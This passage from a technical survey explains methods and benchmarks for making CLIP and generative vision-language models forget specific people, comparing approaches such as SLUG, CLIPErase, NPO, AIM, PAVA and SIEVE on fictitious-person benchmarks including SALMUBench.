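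This goal is milder than pushing the similarity as low as possible. In the earlier example, Nora's photo had a similarity of 0.31 with her own name and 0.27 with the closest wrong one. Training the model to treat her photo and name as a mismatched pair would lower their similarity to that of an ordinary wrong name, which would be less noticeable than a similarity of zero. But Cheng and Amiri tested MultiDelete on ALBEF and BLIP, which have additional layers for combining image and text. Kravets and Namboodiri argue that it cannot be applied to CLIP because CLIP has no such layers.

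### Removal without real photos

Kravets and Namboodiri (2024), in *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, need only the name of what they want to remove. Their method makes its own images:

1. Start with random noise and adjust the pixels until CLIP assigns the image to the chosen name with high probability. The result does not look like the person or object.
2. Add random noise to this image. Train the image encoder to give the clean and noisy versions similar embeddings, and the text encoder to bring the name's embedding close to that of the noisy version.
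3. Change only the layers with the largest average gradients.
4. Stop when CLIP no longer recognises the synthetic images. If it still does, use stronger noise and change more layers.

CLIP no longer detects the features it associates with the name in the noisy image, so moving both embeddings towards that image breaks the link between name and face. Because it moves embeddings towards a target, the method is closer to the backdoor than to gradient ascent, although nobody chooses the target.

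On a ResNet-50, average accuracy on the 12 removed categories, which included kinds of cars, dogs and flowers, fell from 66.9% to 4.6%, while accuracy on related categories stayed within half a point. Letting every layer change cut accuracy on the related categories to about 3%. Training only the image encoder barely worked, leaving 60.6% accuracy on the removed categories. SLUG succeeded by changing one layer of one encoder, which suggests that the weak result comes from the loss used here and is not a general rule about CLIP.

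Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026), in *SALMUBench*, object that the targets used to test MultiDelete, CLIPErase and this method are not private information. However, Kravets and Namboodiri did run a small trial on three actors from a collection of 105 celebrities. On ViT-B/16, naming accuracy fell from 88% to 9% for Gal Gadot, from 96% to 22% for Henry Cavill and from 100% to 0% for Amanda Crew. Accuracy on the other celebrities changed by less than half a percentage point. The method caused less collateral forgetting than SLUG, but it did not completely remove Gadot or Cavill.

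Kravets and Namboodiri also tested whether images had become harder to match with each other. After a category was removed, searching with its name gave a correct first result 8% of the time, down from 83%, while searching with an image did so 33% of the time, down from 42%. They consider breaking the link between text and image sufficient, since CLIP can also match images of things it has never been able to name. This is less reassuring when the category is a person, because somebody with one labelled photo of Nora could still use the edited encoder to find others, even if CLIP no longer links her name to her face.

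Later methods need no images at all. Kravets and Namboodiri (2025), in *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation*, adapt the space that images and text share. *Erasing CLIP Memories* (2025) changes the image encoder's final layer by a direct calculation. If u is the embedding of the name, scaled to length 1, and v is the embedding of an image, the edited encoder returns

v′ = v − (u · v) u

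This removes the part of v that points towards the name, so the similarity between v and the name becomes exactly zero. If there are several captions for the same person, the calculation removes every direction they span. *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP* (2025) combines captions with synthetic image embeddings in a similar way, and can limit the removal to one kind of picture, such as drawings.

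The calculation applies to every image, so it also changes how closely photos of people with similar names match their own names. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged. LLaVA takes its image features from before the final layer, so this edit would not stop it from naming anyone.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data about the person or concept | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the text encoder | A name | Ordinary captions |
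| Backdoor in the image encoder | About 30 photos | Ordinary photos and a collection of faces |
| SLUG | 1,000 to 6,000 image-caption pairs | About 7,900 image-caption pairs |
| CLIPErase | Captioned images, about 300 in the Flickr30K test | The remaining captioned images |
| MultiDelete | Captioned images | Other captioned images |
| Synthetic images | A name | None |
| Removing the name's direction | A name | None |

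SLUG needs little computing but a lot of data. Its image-caption pairs came from LAION-400M, the model's own training set, which a company may not have, and Nora has only twelve such pairs. The forget loss could be computed on new photos captioned with her name, but Cai, Tan and Asif did not test whether a dozen photos give a reliable gradient, or whether SLUG works for someone the model recognises only weakly.

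The methods that need only a name avoid this problem, but they can't distinguish Nora from other people with the same name. The backdoor in the image encoder can distinguish them, but it makes the model worse at recognizing other faces.

Cai, Tan and Asif state that they cannot claim SLUG erases a person completely, and that adversarial prompts may still retrieve the information.

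## Removing a person from a model that answers in sentences

A generative vision-language model can match Nora Whitfield's face with her name, as CLIP can, but it can also give out facts about her. Someone can show the chat service a photo and ask who she is or where she works, or type her name and ask where she works without a photo. The service may still give her workplace to anyone who types her name after an edit stops the image encoder from distinguishing her face, and it may still name her from a photo after an edit removes her workplace from the language model.

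Researchers disagree about how much a model should forget about a person. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) want it to lose the person's details whether the question comes with a photo or only a name (*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*). Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) remove what the model can tell from a photo but keep what it can tell from the name (*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*). A company that wants both gone can run ordinary language-model unlearning afterwards. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) add that the model should still describe visible features such as hair (*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*). The user can already see those features in the photo, and removing the ability to describe them could damage the model's general vision.

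### Fictitious people as test subjects

Researchers can measure what a model has lost only if they know what it had learned before, and this is uncertain for a pretrained model such as LLaVA. Most researchers therefore invent people, fine-tune the model on them, and then remove some of them.

MLLMU-Bench contains profiles of 500 invented people, each with a computer-generated portrait and made-up details such as a job and a home town. The researcher fine-tunes a model on all 500 and then removes 25, 50 or 75 of them. The tests cover the removed people, the same people with altered portraits and rephrased questions, the remaining invented people, and 153 real celebrities who were not targeted for removal. Half of the questions include a portrait, and the other half are text only.

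Ma and colleagues built FIUBench from 400 synthetic faces. To avoid lookalikes, they sorted a larger collection into 400 groups by CLIP embedding and took one face from each. They paired the faces at random with names, health records and criminal histories, and generated 20 questions per face. Before fine-tuning, only 3.4% of LLaVA's answers about a sample of 100 faces matched the invented facts, so nearly all its later correct answers came from the fine-tuning. A third benchmark, CLEAR, adds portraits to 200 authors invented for an earlier text-only benchmark. It has 3,770 questions with images and 4,000 without, according to *MMUnlearner* (2025).

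With this design, the researcher knows exactly which records the model learned each person from, and has a control group of people the model learned in the same way. Retraining a reference model without one person also takes little compute, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

However, the models do not always learn the invented people well. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 25 people they were about to remove, using five multiple-choice questions with portraits per person. The model answered 39.2% of the 125 questions correctly, while guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it had little knowledge to remove. Qwen3-VL-8B had learned more and scored 68%. Lee and colleagues also object that the altered portraits in MLLMU-Bench often no longer look like the same person, even to humans. ReMem, a benchmark from 2026, tries to correct both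 problems by teaching the people more thoroughly and giving each of them several separate photos.

The results also may not carry over to people the model learnt about in pretraining. It learns about a fictitious person through a few rounds of direct questions and answers, often with a single portrait. A real person may appear in news captions, team pages and group photos, so the same fact reaches the model in many forms. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Identity Lives* that facts about fictitious people may therefore be stored in a more sharply defined part of the model than facts about real people. *CLEAR* (2024) lists varied faces and noisy captions among the difficulties that synthetic people do not cover. The trial of SLUG on LLaVA used real celebrities, but they are far better known than Nora.

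### Negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent works on a generative model much as it does on CLIP. It makes the recorded answers less probable, and it also tends to continue until the model breaks. Researchers often add a loss term for the retain set. Gradient difference continues ordinary training on questions about other people, while KL minimisation keeps the model's probabilities on those questions close to the original ones.

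Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead changes how hard training pushes. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean of log[1 + (p / p_ref)^β]

where p is the probability that the edited model gives to a recorded answer in the forget set, p_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, and β is a positive setting. With r = p / p_ref, each step pushes as hard as gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At r = 1 this factor is 1. With β = 0.4, it falls to 0.57 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.27 once it is a hundredth as probable. The push therefore weakens as the answer disappears.

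Ko and colleagues use the unedited model as the reference, which every company already has. Liu and colleagues describe a reference fine-tuned only on the people to be kept. That is easy to produce for fictitious people, but for people the model learnt about in pretraining, it would require the retraining that the company wants to avoid.

NPO's loss contains nothing about other people, so it delays the damage but does not prevent it. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove 50 people from LLaVA, accuracy fell to zero for the removed people, the other invented people and the celebrities.

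### Choosing which weights to change

*MMUnlearner* protects other knowledge with a mask, a list that marks each weight as trainable or fixed. Wang and colleagues, who adopt the same idea, compute a ratio for each weight:

R = (gradient of the loss on the removed faces)² / (gradient of the loss on everything to be kept)²

The edit changes only weights whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The ratio is a weight's squared gradient on the forget set divided by its squared gradient on the retain set, which includes what the model can say about the removed people when given only their names. Suppose one weight has gradients of 0.6 on the forget set and 0.2 on the retain set, and another has 0.9 on both. Their ratios are 9 and 1, so the first is the better choice. SalUn, which considers only the forget set, would prefer the second.

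*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduced MANU, which scores neurons in the image encoder and the language model by how much they contribute to the forget set compared with the retain set, then switches off those with the highest scores. Its results vary widely. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ko and colleagues found that it reduced correct answers about the removed people from 84% to 46% and about other people from 83.4% to 45.7%. On ReMem, Lee and colleagues found that correct answers fell from 93.3% to 20.0% for the removed person but only from 100% to 96.9% for others.

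Results for the same method often differ between papers. With the same benchmark, model and share of people to remove (5%), gradient ascent left multiple-choice accuracy at 22.4% in one paper and 43.2% in another, so a ranking of methods is meaningful only within one paper.

Wang and colleagues train only the image encoder and the network that connects it to the language model, because research suggests that these parts recognise the person and the language model then supplies the facts. If so, preventing recognition is enough to stop the model from giving those facts when shown a photo. Their visual knowledge distillation adds a loss that keeps the visual features of other people's photos close to those of the original model. The features come from the connecting network's output, so training on this loss doesn't require backpropagating through the whole language model. They also prune some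 neurons and use a mask. The table shows how much each protection contributed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured by the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Training of the vision side | Removed people, photo | Removed people, name only | Other people, photo | Celebrities, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| No protection | 15.8 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
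| Mask | 33.2 | 33.4 | 39.1 | 40.5 |
| Distillation | 30.8 | 30.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| Mask and distillation | 29.8 | 35.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 |

With both protections, accuracy on the removed people fell close to the level of random guessing, while accuracy on the other people hardly changed. The effect was smaller on Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on the removed people fell from 55.2% to 42.8%.

The change in the column for names is puzzling. Wang and colleagues kept the language model frozen and asked these questions without a photo, so the answers should have stayed exactly the same. A blank image in place of the photo could explain the change, but the paper doesn't mention one.

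### Working without other people's photos

MMUnlearner, MANU and visual knowledge distillation all need a retain set, which a company may have deleted or never had. Ko and colleagues add that assembling a new one would recreate the privacy problem, because to remove Nora, the company would have to collect photos and details of other people who never agreed to it. Using only the forget set avoids this, but such an edit can easily destroy everything else the model has learned, as happens with gradient ascent and NPO.

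AIM and PAVA, two methods from overlapping teams at the Korean institute KAIST, protect other people without using their photos during the removal.

### AIM changes the image encoder

AIM first determines what the encoder should output once the model no longer recognises the person, then trains the encoder to produce that output.

1. Write about eight questions on matters such as name, occupation and birthplace. The true answers are not needed.
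2. Keep the model fixed and train a single pattern of pixel changes, T, which is the same for every photo. Adding T to a photo of a removed person should make the model reply that it doesn't know. Lee and colleagues call T a universal visual prompt.
3. For each photo V, record the features that the original encoder gives to V + T. These are the targets.
4. Train the encoder to give the plain photo V those target features, so that the pattern is no longer necessary.

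The loss for T has two further terms. One keeps the pattern small, and the other makes it shift all the photos' features in a similar direction. Without a common direction, the changes that different photos would make to the encoder cancel out. When Lee and colleagues dropped the direction term, the model forgot almost nothing.

The protection for other people is in the last step. Each update to the encoder's weights is

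Δθ = −η · (F_full − F_f)⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the distance to the target features, and η sets the step size. F_full estimates, for each weight, how strongly changing it would alter the features of everybody in the training data. F_f is the part due to the removed people, so F_full − F_f describes everybody else. Dividing by this difference makes the steps smaller for weights that other people's features depend on and larger for the rest. This is called the Fisher constraint, after the Fisher information that F estimates.

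The company has to compute F_full while it still has the training photos, but it can then delete the photos and keep only F_full. AIM therefore suits a company that plans ahead, but someone who downloads a model can't use AIM on it unless the developer supplies F_full.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether a pattern can separate identity from appearance. They trained a pattern on four identity questions, then asked the models 11 others. LLaVA declined to answer every time, and Qwen3-VL declined 85% of the time. On questions about visible things such as glasses, LLaVA declined only 10% of the time, but 63.3% of its answers kept their meaning, compared with 85.2% for Qwen3-VL.

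The full method largely preserved what the model knew about other people but removed only part of what it knew about the targets. After 25 people were removed from Qwen3-VL, multiple-choice accuracy on them fell from 68.0% to 53.6%. Accuracy on other invented people fell from 69.0% to 66.4%, and accuracy on celebrities did not fall. On LLaVA, correct answers about the removed people fell only from 49 to 44 of 125. KL minimisation, which used the retain set, lowered accuracy on the people removed from Qwen3-VL to 2.4% and matched AIM's accuracy on other people. Because 2.4% is far below chance, the result suggests that the model had stopped choosing valid options for the removed people's photos.

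AIM better preserved LLaVA's ability to interpret images. After removal with AIM, 82.7% of the model's answers about what was visible in the removed people's photos kept their meaning, compared with 66.2% with NPO and 33.3% with MMUnlearner.

The model is trained to answer "I don't know" about the removed person, but after editing it tends to confuse that person with somebody else. When asked about the job of the fictitious Kenji Tanaka, it answered that Akira Kimura was a cafe server. In one case it also confused a person who should not have been removed with someone else. Such an error could attach a stranger's name and details to Nora's face.

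Testing on portraits may also make the method look more effective than it would be on other photos. The pattern that Lee and colleagues trained on MLLMU-Bench resembles the outline of a face, because every picture is a close-up with the features in roughly the same place. A fixed pattern may work less well on snapshots and group photos, where Nora's face could be anywhere.

### PAVA changes part of the language model

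Ko and colleagues began by looking for the place where a fine-tuned model keeps facts about a person. They used causal tracing:

1. Show the model a person's photo, ask where the person lives, and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Replace the photo with someone else's. The probability falls.
3. Repeat the second run, but copy the activity of one component from the first run. If the probability recovers, that component carries information about the person.

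In LLaVA-1.5, the strongest recovery came from the MLPs, the blocks that process each position in the sequence separately. For questions with a photo, it came from layers 7 to 12 of the language model, at the positions of the image. For questions with a name, it came from layers 0 to 5, at the position of the name.

A component can pass on information without storing it, so they also copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which had never learned the people. Copying only the language model's MLPs restored about 80% as much as copying both its MLPs and its attention blocks, while copying only the attention blocks restored 58%. The gain was greatest around layers 8 to 15, close to the layers identified by tracing.

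PAVA (Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring) trains only the quarter of the language model's MLP layers that had the strongest effect in tracing. It applies NPO to questions about the person and adds an anchor, which trains the model to keep the answers it gave before the edit to questions that don't depend on who the person is, such as the hair colour or background in the same photos. The total loss is the NPO loss plus three times the anchor loss. PAVA requires no photos of anyone else.

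The table shows the percentage of free-form answers that another language model judged to share any fact with the correct answer. Lower is better for removed people, and higher is better for others.

| Model | People removed | Removed people, before | After | Other people, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25 | 84 | 36 | 83.4 | 74.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25 | 72 | 46 | 71.1 | 63.5 |
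| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 | 80 | 62 | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 89 | 73 | 82.9 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50 | 75 | 58 | 70.2 | 60.9 |

The first row shows the paper's main success, and the results in the other rows are considerably weaker. On Qwen3-VL, gradient difference with a retain set also reached 62% for the removed people and kept 84.2% for the other people.

The choice of layers matters. On Qwen2.5-VL, training the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers reduced correct answers to 0.7% for everyone, so the model no longer worked. After applying NPO to the whole language model, 60% of answers for the removed people were still correct. Restricting NPO to the selected layers lowered this to 50%, and adding the anchor lowered it to 36%. Tracing other groups of fictitious people selected almost the same layers, so a company would need to find them only once per model.

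PAVA needs the recorded facts as well as the photos, because NPO lowers the probability of particular answers. To remove Nora's workplace, the company has to know or find out what the model outputs about it. Ko and colleagues treat a wrong answer of the right kind as ideal, so the service might confidently give her workplace as a clinic where she has never worked.

### Which part to edit

AIM does not change the language model, while PAVA does not change the image encoder. Ko and colleagues argue against editing the encoder because the weights that matter for identity and those that matter for visible attributes overlap most there and least in the language model's MLPs. Some of AIM's measurements support this concern. Without the Fisher constraint, encoder updates that would remove some people tended to push other people's features in the opposite direction from the one needed to preserve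 them, especially in later layers.

The evidence for editing the encoder is mostly practical. AIM's edit preserved most answers about visible content, so a careful edit is possible despite the overlap. Lee and colleagues found that questions about the same person produce similar activity in the model, while questions about appearance group by topic. The grouping by person largely disappeared for people who were not in the fine-tuning data. This activity was measured in the language model's last layer, so the results do not show that the encoder stores identity.

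PAVA's evidence is also incomplete, because it doesn't show what an equally careful edit of the image encoder would achieve. The copying experiment compared only parts of the language model, and the later comparison of editing targets left out the encoder.

The two papers can be compared on one test, because both removed the smallest group in ReMem from LLaVA-1.5-7B and their unedited models had the same scores. Ko and colleagues describe this group as a single person. The figures are percentages of answers containing the right keywords. The results for MMUnlearner and MANU come from AIM's paper.

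| Method | Retain set | Removed person | Same person, new photos and wording | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| AIM | Not during removal | 30 | 45 | 77 |
| PAVA | No | 37 | 38 | 96 |
| MMUnlearner | Yes | 23 | 24 | 96 |
| MANU | Yes | 20 | 24 | 97 |

Here PAVA preserved much more of the model's knowledge of other people than the other method did, and removed about as much knowledge of the target person. Neither method uses a retain set, and both removed less than methods that do. Each result comes from a single run, which is not enough to determine which part of the model to edit.

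The two positions are also compatible. If the encoder recognises a person and the language model supplies the facts, an edit to either can stop the answer. Sun and colleagues found that neither side of the model was consistently the best place to edit, so the choice depends on what has to stop working. After AIM, the language model can still say everything it could before about Nora when somebody types her name. PAVA can also edit the separate layers that handle names, but it leaves the encoder unchanged. If that encoder came from CLIP, anyone with CLIP's text encoder could still match her photo to her name. This matters more for people learnt in pretraining than for fictitious ones, whom CLIP has never seen.

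Newer designs can also give information about a person's identity more routes into the language model. Qwen3-VL feeds features from several intermediate layers of the encoder into the language model, so Lee and colleagues had to set targets for all of them. If they had changed only the encoder's final output, the intermediate features could still have carried the person's identity into the language model.

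### Removing some facts and keeping others

Nora might not mind the service identifying her as a physiotherapist but want it to stop giving her date of birth. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such requests. The same person and photo appear in both the forget set and the retain set, but with different questions.

SIEVE works on the language model's attention blocks. At each position, attention computes a weighted sum, O = P · V. The weights P determine which other positions the model draws on, and the values V are the content it takes from them. Goh and colleagues alternate between training on forbidden questions and training on permitted ones. For forbidden questions, training makes the recorded answer less probable and pushes V towards zero. For permitted questions, it makes the recorded answer more probable and keeps V close to its original value.

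SIEVE edits the attention values because changing only the attention pattern, P, would leave the content in place, where a different pattern could reach it again. In a comparison on LLaVA, an edit that acted on P through the attention keys caused about as much forgetting as SIEVE, but correct fill-in answers to permitted questions fell from 29.6% to 5.5%, compared with 28.0% under SIEVE.

The two goals still conflict. When the photo comes before the question, the values at the photo's positions are the same for forbidden and permitted questions, because each position draws only on earlier ones. Training pushes these shared values towards zero and back, and the two cases differ only from the question onwards. This may be why the term that preserves V is important. Without it, multiple-choice accuracy on permitted questions fell to 18.5% on LLaVA, compared with 39.2% for the full method.

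The table shows the multiple-choice results for questions with photos, in percent.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After | Qwen2-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 69.7 | 20.1 | 52.8 | 27.7 |
| Forbidden, altered photo and wording | 50.2 | 44.4 | 45.6 | 28.0 |
| Permitted | 43.8 | 39.2 | 62.2 | 57.7 |
| Celebrities | 46.2 | 43.9 | 63.1 | 67.8 |

The forgetting extended to altered photos and new wording on Qwen2-VL, but mostly not on LLaVA. The method therefore hid the facts on LLaVA much less well than the drop from 69.7% to 20.1% suggests.

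SIEVE also needs a retain set, and its tests did not remove anyone's name. The forbidden facts were birthplace, occupation, date of birth, salary, residence and medical information. The permitted facts included name, education and hobbies. Someone who gets Nora's name from her photo can often find her occupation with a web search, so removing facts like these is no substitute for breaking the link between her face and her name.

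### Training the model to decline

A company can also train its model to refuse questions about particular people. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing every recorded answer about 20 fictitious people with a sentence such as "I cannot answer that" and continuing ordinary training on everyone else. The model stopped answering private questions and lost little of its other ability. But membership inference attacks, which use a model's behaviour to detect whether particular data were in its training set, showed that it still retained the answers. The training rewards the model for beginning with a refusal, and it can learn to do that without losing the facts.

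Adding an instruction at the start of each conversation takes even less work, because it changes no weights. Liu and colleagues told models not to reveal private information and found this less effective than the gradient-based methods. On LLaVA, the instruction ranked last in every comparison of how much the model withheld about the people to be removed.

A model that declines to identify anybody from a photo protects even people who never made a request, which no removal method does. The company doesn't need Nora's photos or a list of names. Nobody can tell from a general refusal who complained, whereas a refusal that applied only to Nora would suggest that she had.

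The protection works only if the model refuses every time and users have no other access to it. The commercial models that Webster and Furon tested did not always refuse. A rule against naming people may not cover a question about where the person in the photo works, and it doesn't stop the model from answering questions that start from Nora's name. Anyone who has the weights can bypass the refusal by using the image encoder on its own to compare Nora's photo with labelled photos of her.

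## How close an edited model comes to a retrained one, and at what cost

Measuring how close an edited CLIP model comes to a retrained one requires training CLIP from scratch without the data to be removed. Selvas-Sala and colleagues did this for SALMUBench, a benchmark they presented at CVPR 2026. They trained two ViT-B/16 models with the same settings and random seed. The clean model learned from about 400 million image-caption pairs, and the compromised model learned from the same pairs plus about 60,000 more that link fictitious people to private facts.

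The people began as computer-generated faces. An image generator made about 100 pictures of each face in varied poses and places, and 774 people remained after filtering. Each has a name, city, job, phone number, email address, bank account number and blood type. Every caption gives the name and one other fact, and a language model varied the wording so that an edit can't succeed by targeting a single phrase. A face-recognition program measured an average similarity of 0.66 between pictures of the same person and 0.10 between pictures of different people, so the pictures show distinct people.

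### People and facts that should survive

Selvas-Sala and colleagues divided the 774 people into two groups of 387. In the first group, the edit should remove half of the people completely and keep the other half, the held-out people. In the second group, the edit should remove half of the facts about each person and keep the rest, the held-out facts. If Nora Whitfield were in the second group, the edit might have to remove her phone number from the model but not her job.

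The forget set contains 30,468 pairs. An unlearning method may use these and a retain set of harmless pairs, but none of the held-out data. Testing on the held-out people and facts therefore reveals collateral forgetting that a test on the retain set would miss.

The clean model was trained without the forget set or the held-out pairs, so it is not quite the retrained reference that the formal definition requires. Selvas-Sala and colleagues therefore use it as the target only for what the edit should remove, and use the compromised model as the target for everything the edit should keep. The average cosine similarity between pictures and captions should fall from 0.322 to 0.142 for the forget set and stay at 0.321 for the held-out people.

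The target of 0.142 may be somewhat too low. A model trained on the held-out pairs would learn that captions with private details tend to appear with portraits, which would probably raise the similarity for the removed people too. Nobody has trained that model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The main measures

The benchmark's main measure of forgetting is retrieval. For each picture in the forget set, the model ranks 2,001 candidate captions, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the right caption's rank. A right caption in tenth place, for example, scores 0.1. The compromised model scores 0.236 and the clean model 0.001.

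A random ranking of the captions would score about 0.004. The clean model probably scores lower because some of the wrong captions are harmless descriptions, which fit a portrait better than any phone number. This makes scores near zero hard to interpret. If 1,000 harmless captions rank above the right private caption, the score is only about 0.001, even if the model ranks the right phone number above all the wrong ones.

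A matching test helps close this gap. It trains a simple classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones using only the similarity within each pair. The classifier is right 95.1% of the time with the compromised model and 60.2% with the clean one. Guessing would be right half the time, and the clean model's result may be higher than that because a name or city can suit a person's apparent origin.

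The naming test resembles the identity inference attack but scores each photo separately. For each photo, the model picks one of the roughly 580 names in the forget set. The compromised model picks the right name for 8.4% of photos, and the clean model does so for 1.1%.

For comparison, Selvas-Sala and colleagues tested an independent ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. It had a similarity of 0.149, scored 63.2% on the matching test and correctly named the person in 0.5% of photos. Two models that never learned about these people can therefore differ by this much.

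### Results for nine methods

Three of the nine methods are simple kinds of fine-tuning. One gives the pictures in the forget set harmless captions, another shuffles their captions, and the third continues ordinary training on 80,000 other pairs. A fourth method minimises the similarity between the pictures and captions in the forget set, and a fifth uses gradient ascent on that set. Descent to Delete adds random noise to the weights. VLUnlearn adapts MultiDelete to CLIP, DELETE comes from work on image classifiers, and CLIPErase is a new implementation of the method described earlier.

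The table shows the results at a limit of about 152,000 processed pairs, five times the size of the forget set. Descent to Delete has no such limit on the number of pairs processed.

| Model or method | Retrieval | Matching test | Naming | Similarity, removed pairs | Similarity, held-out people | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised model | 0.236 | 95.1% | 8.4% | 0.322 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
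| Clean model | 0.001 | 60.2% | 1.1% | 0.142 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Harmless captions | 0.055 | 90.7% | 5.6% | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 59.3% | 0.2% | 0.212 | 0.212 | 54.8% |
| Similarity minimisation | 0.001 | 59.3% | 0.2% | −0.429 | −0.420 | 61.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.009 | 65.7% | 2.3% | 0.055 | 0.063 | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other pairs | 0.003 | 64.6% | 0.5% | 0.208 | 0.209 | 63.8% |
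| Descent to Delete | 0.008 | 64.4% | 0.7% | 0.227 | 0.228 | 64.4% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 54.2% | 0.6% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| DELETE | 0.001 | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.022 | 0.023 | 63.2% |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 63.4% |

Selvas-Sala and colleagues distinguish three types of failure: ineffective forgetting, catastrophic damage and over-generalised forgetting.

Training with harmless captions is ineffective. It lowered the retrieval score by about three quarters, but the model still identified nine in ten pairs correctly in the matching test. Longer training and higher learning rates did not bring the retrieval score down to the target.

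Shuffling captions and minimising similarity both severely damage the model. Shuffling lowers ImageNet accuracy by nine points. Minimising similarity lowers it by only 2.3 points with this amount of training, but accuracy falls to 46.9% after four times as much.

Gradient ascent, DELETE and CLIPErase over-generalise, which means they also affect people who were not meant to be removed. CLIPErase, for example, reduces similarity to 0.023 for the removed pairs and to 0.024 for the held-out people, whose similarity should have stayed at 0.321. All three methods hardly affect ImageNet accuracy, so a company that checked only the removed people and general ability might miss the problem and accept the result.

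For every method in the table, the two similarities differ by at most 0.009, and the results for held-out facts are almost identical. By this measure, none of the methods selectively removes the target people. VLUnlearn does better than CLIPErase, but it still lowers the similarity for held-out people by about a third.

Yang and colleagues reported that CLIPErase preserves performance on the retain set. That doesn't contradict these results, because held-out people are in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so the loss doesn't protect them directly. A company would face the same problem, since it can't put everyone the model should still recognise into a retain set.

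Fine-tuning on other pairs uses no information about who should be removed, yet it reduces naming to 0.5% and retrieval to 0.003. Much of the forgetting that the targeted methods achieve here may therefore be a general loss of weakly learned facts. In the tests of SLUG, by contrast, fine-tuning on other data hardly reduced the recognition of celebrities. Those tests used about a tenth as many pairs, and the model had probably learned the celebrities better.

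DELETE and CLIPErase are nearly the same method in this benchmark, because Selvas-Sala and colleagues adapted both to reduce similarity on the forget set while keeping the original similarities on the retain set. The two methods' matching results are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

The other reason is that a lower average similarity doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the held-out people. With a fifth of the training, minimising similarity lowered the average for removed pairs from 0.322 to 0.262, but the model still got 94.8% of the matching test right, because the right captions usually still scored higher than the wrong ones. The benchmark runs the matching test only on the forget set, so it can't show whether the same is true of the held-out people. A company using this design should run the test on both groups.

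Two models with similar overall accuracy may give different results for the same record, so *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) recommends comparing the edited model's result on each removed record with the retrained model's.

### Why scoring below the clean model is also a fault

The clean model never learned the private facts, but it still gives a similarity of 0.142 to a portrait paired with a caption about a stranger, since both concern a person. An edit that lowers that similarity to 0.023 has therefore done more than undo the training on those facts.

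Pushing removed pairs below the clean model's level can damage ordinary descriptions. The benchmark includes harmless captions for 40 of the fictitious people, and their average similarity is 0.305 in the compromised model. CLIPErase lowers this to 0.225 and similarity minimisation to −0.038. Fine-tuning on other pairs, which doesn't overshoot the clean model's level, leaves it at 0.292. Shuffling captions doesn't overshoot either but lowers the average to 0.206, so overshooting is not the only cause of such damage.

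The matching test has a similar lower limit. If the clean model scores 60.2% because it has learned which names are common in which parts of the world, VLUnlearn's score of 54.2% suggests that it has weakened some of this general knowledge.

Selvas-Sala and colleagues also applied four methods to the clean model, which had nothing to remove. A safe method would change almost nothing. Harmless captions moved the similarity only from 0.142 to 0.147, although ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Gradient ascent lowered the similarity to −0.114, and similarity minimisation lowered it to −0.371. These results show that a company can cause harm by running the edit as a precaution when it can't tell whether its model has learned a person's face.

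### Private facts and names

Before any removal, SALMUBench's compromised model correctly named the person in only 8.4% of photos, whereas the unedited model in the SLUG experiments did so in 73% of the celebrity photos. SALMUBench therefore tests the removal of facts such as phone numbers more than the removal of names.

The small number of fictitious people in each training batch may explain why the model named them poorly. A batch of 8,192 pairs contained about 1.2 of the 60,000 private pairs on average. Over 32 passes through the data, the model compared each private photo with about 262,000 wrong captions, of which about 39 concerned private facts. The model could lower its loss mainly by learning that portraits go with captions of this kind, without learning which person each caption described. Some of the similarity that the edits removed from held-out people may have come from this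 general association. A method might separate people better when the model has learned each person's details well.

Neither SLUG nor the backdoor method was among the nine. The backdoor in the text encoder responds to a name, so it might leave the link between Nora's face and her phone number when the caption gives only the number. The backdoor in the image encoder responds to her face and could break both links. However, it destroyed recognition of celebrities in FaceScrub, so it might also do badly on held-out people.

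### The computing that retraining needs

One training run for SALMUBench took about 65 hours on 128 H100 graphics processors, or about 8,320 GPU-hours. The model went through 400 million pairs 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $25,000.

The backdoor method processes far less data than the training run did. Removing names takes 102,400 captions in all, and the training run processed 125,000 times as many image-text pairs. Removing faces takes 25,600 images, and the training run processed 500,000 times as many pairs. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per name and 1.55 seconds per face, so 64 names add about 4.5 seconds and 64 faces add about 100 seconds.

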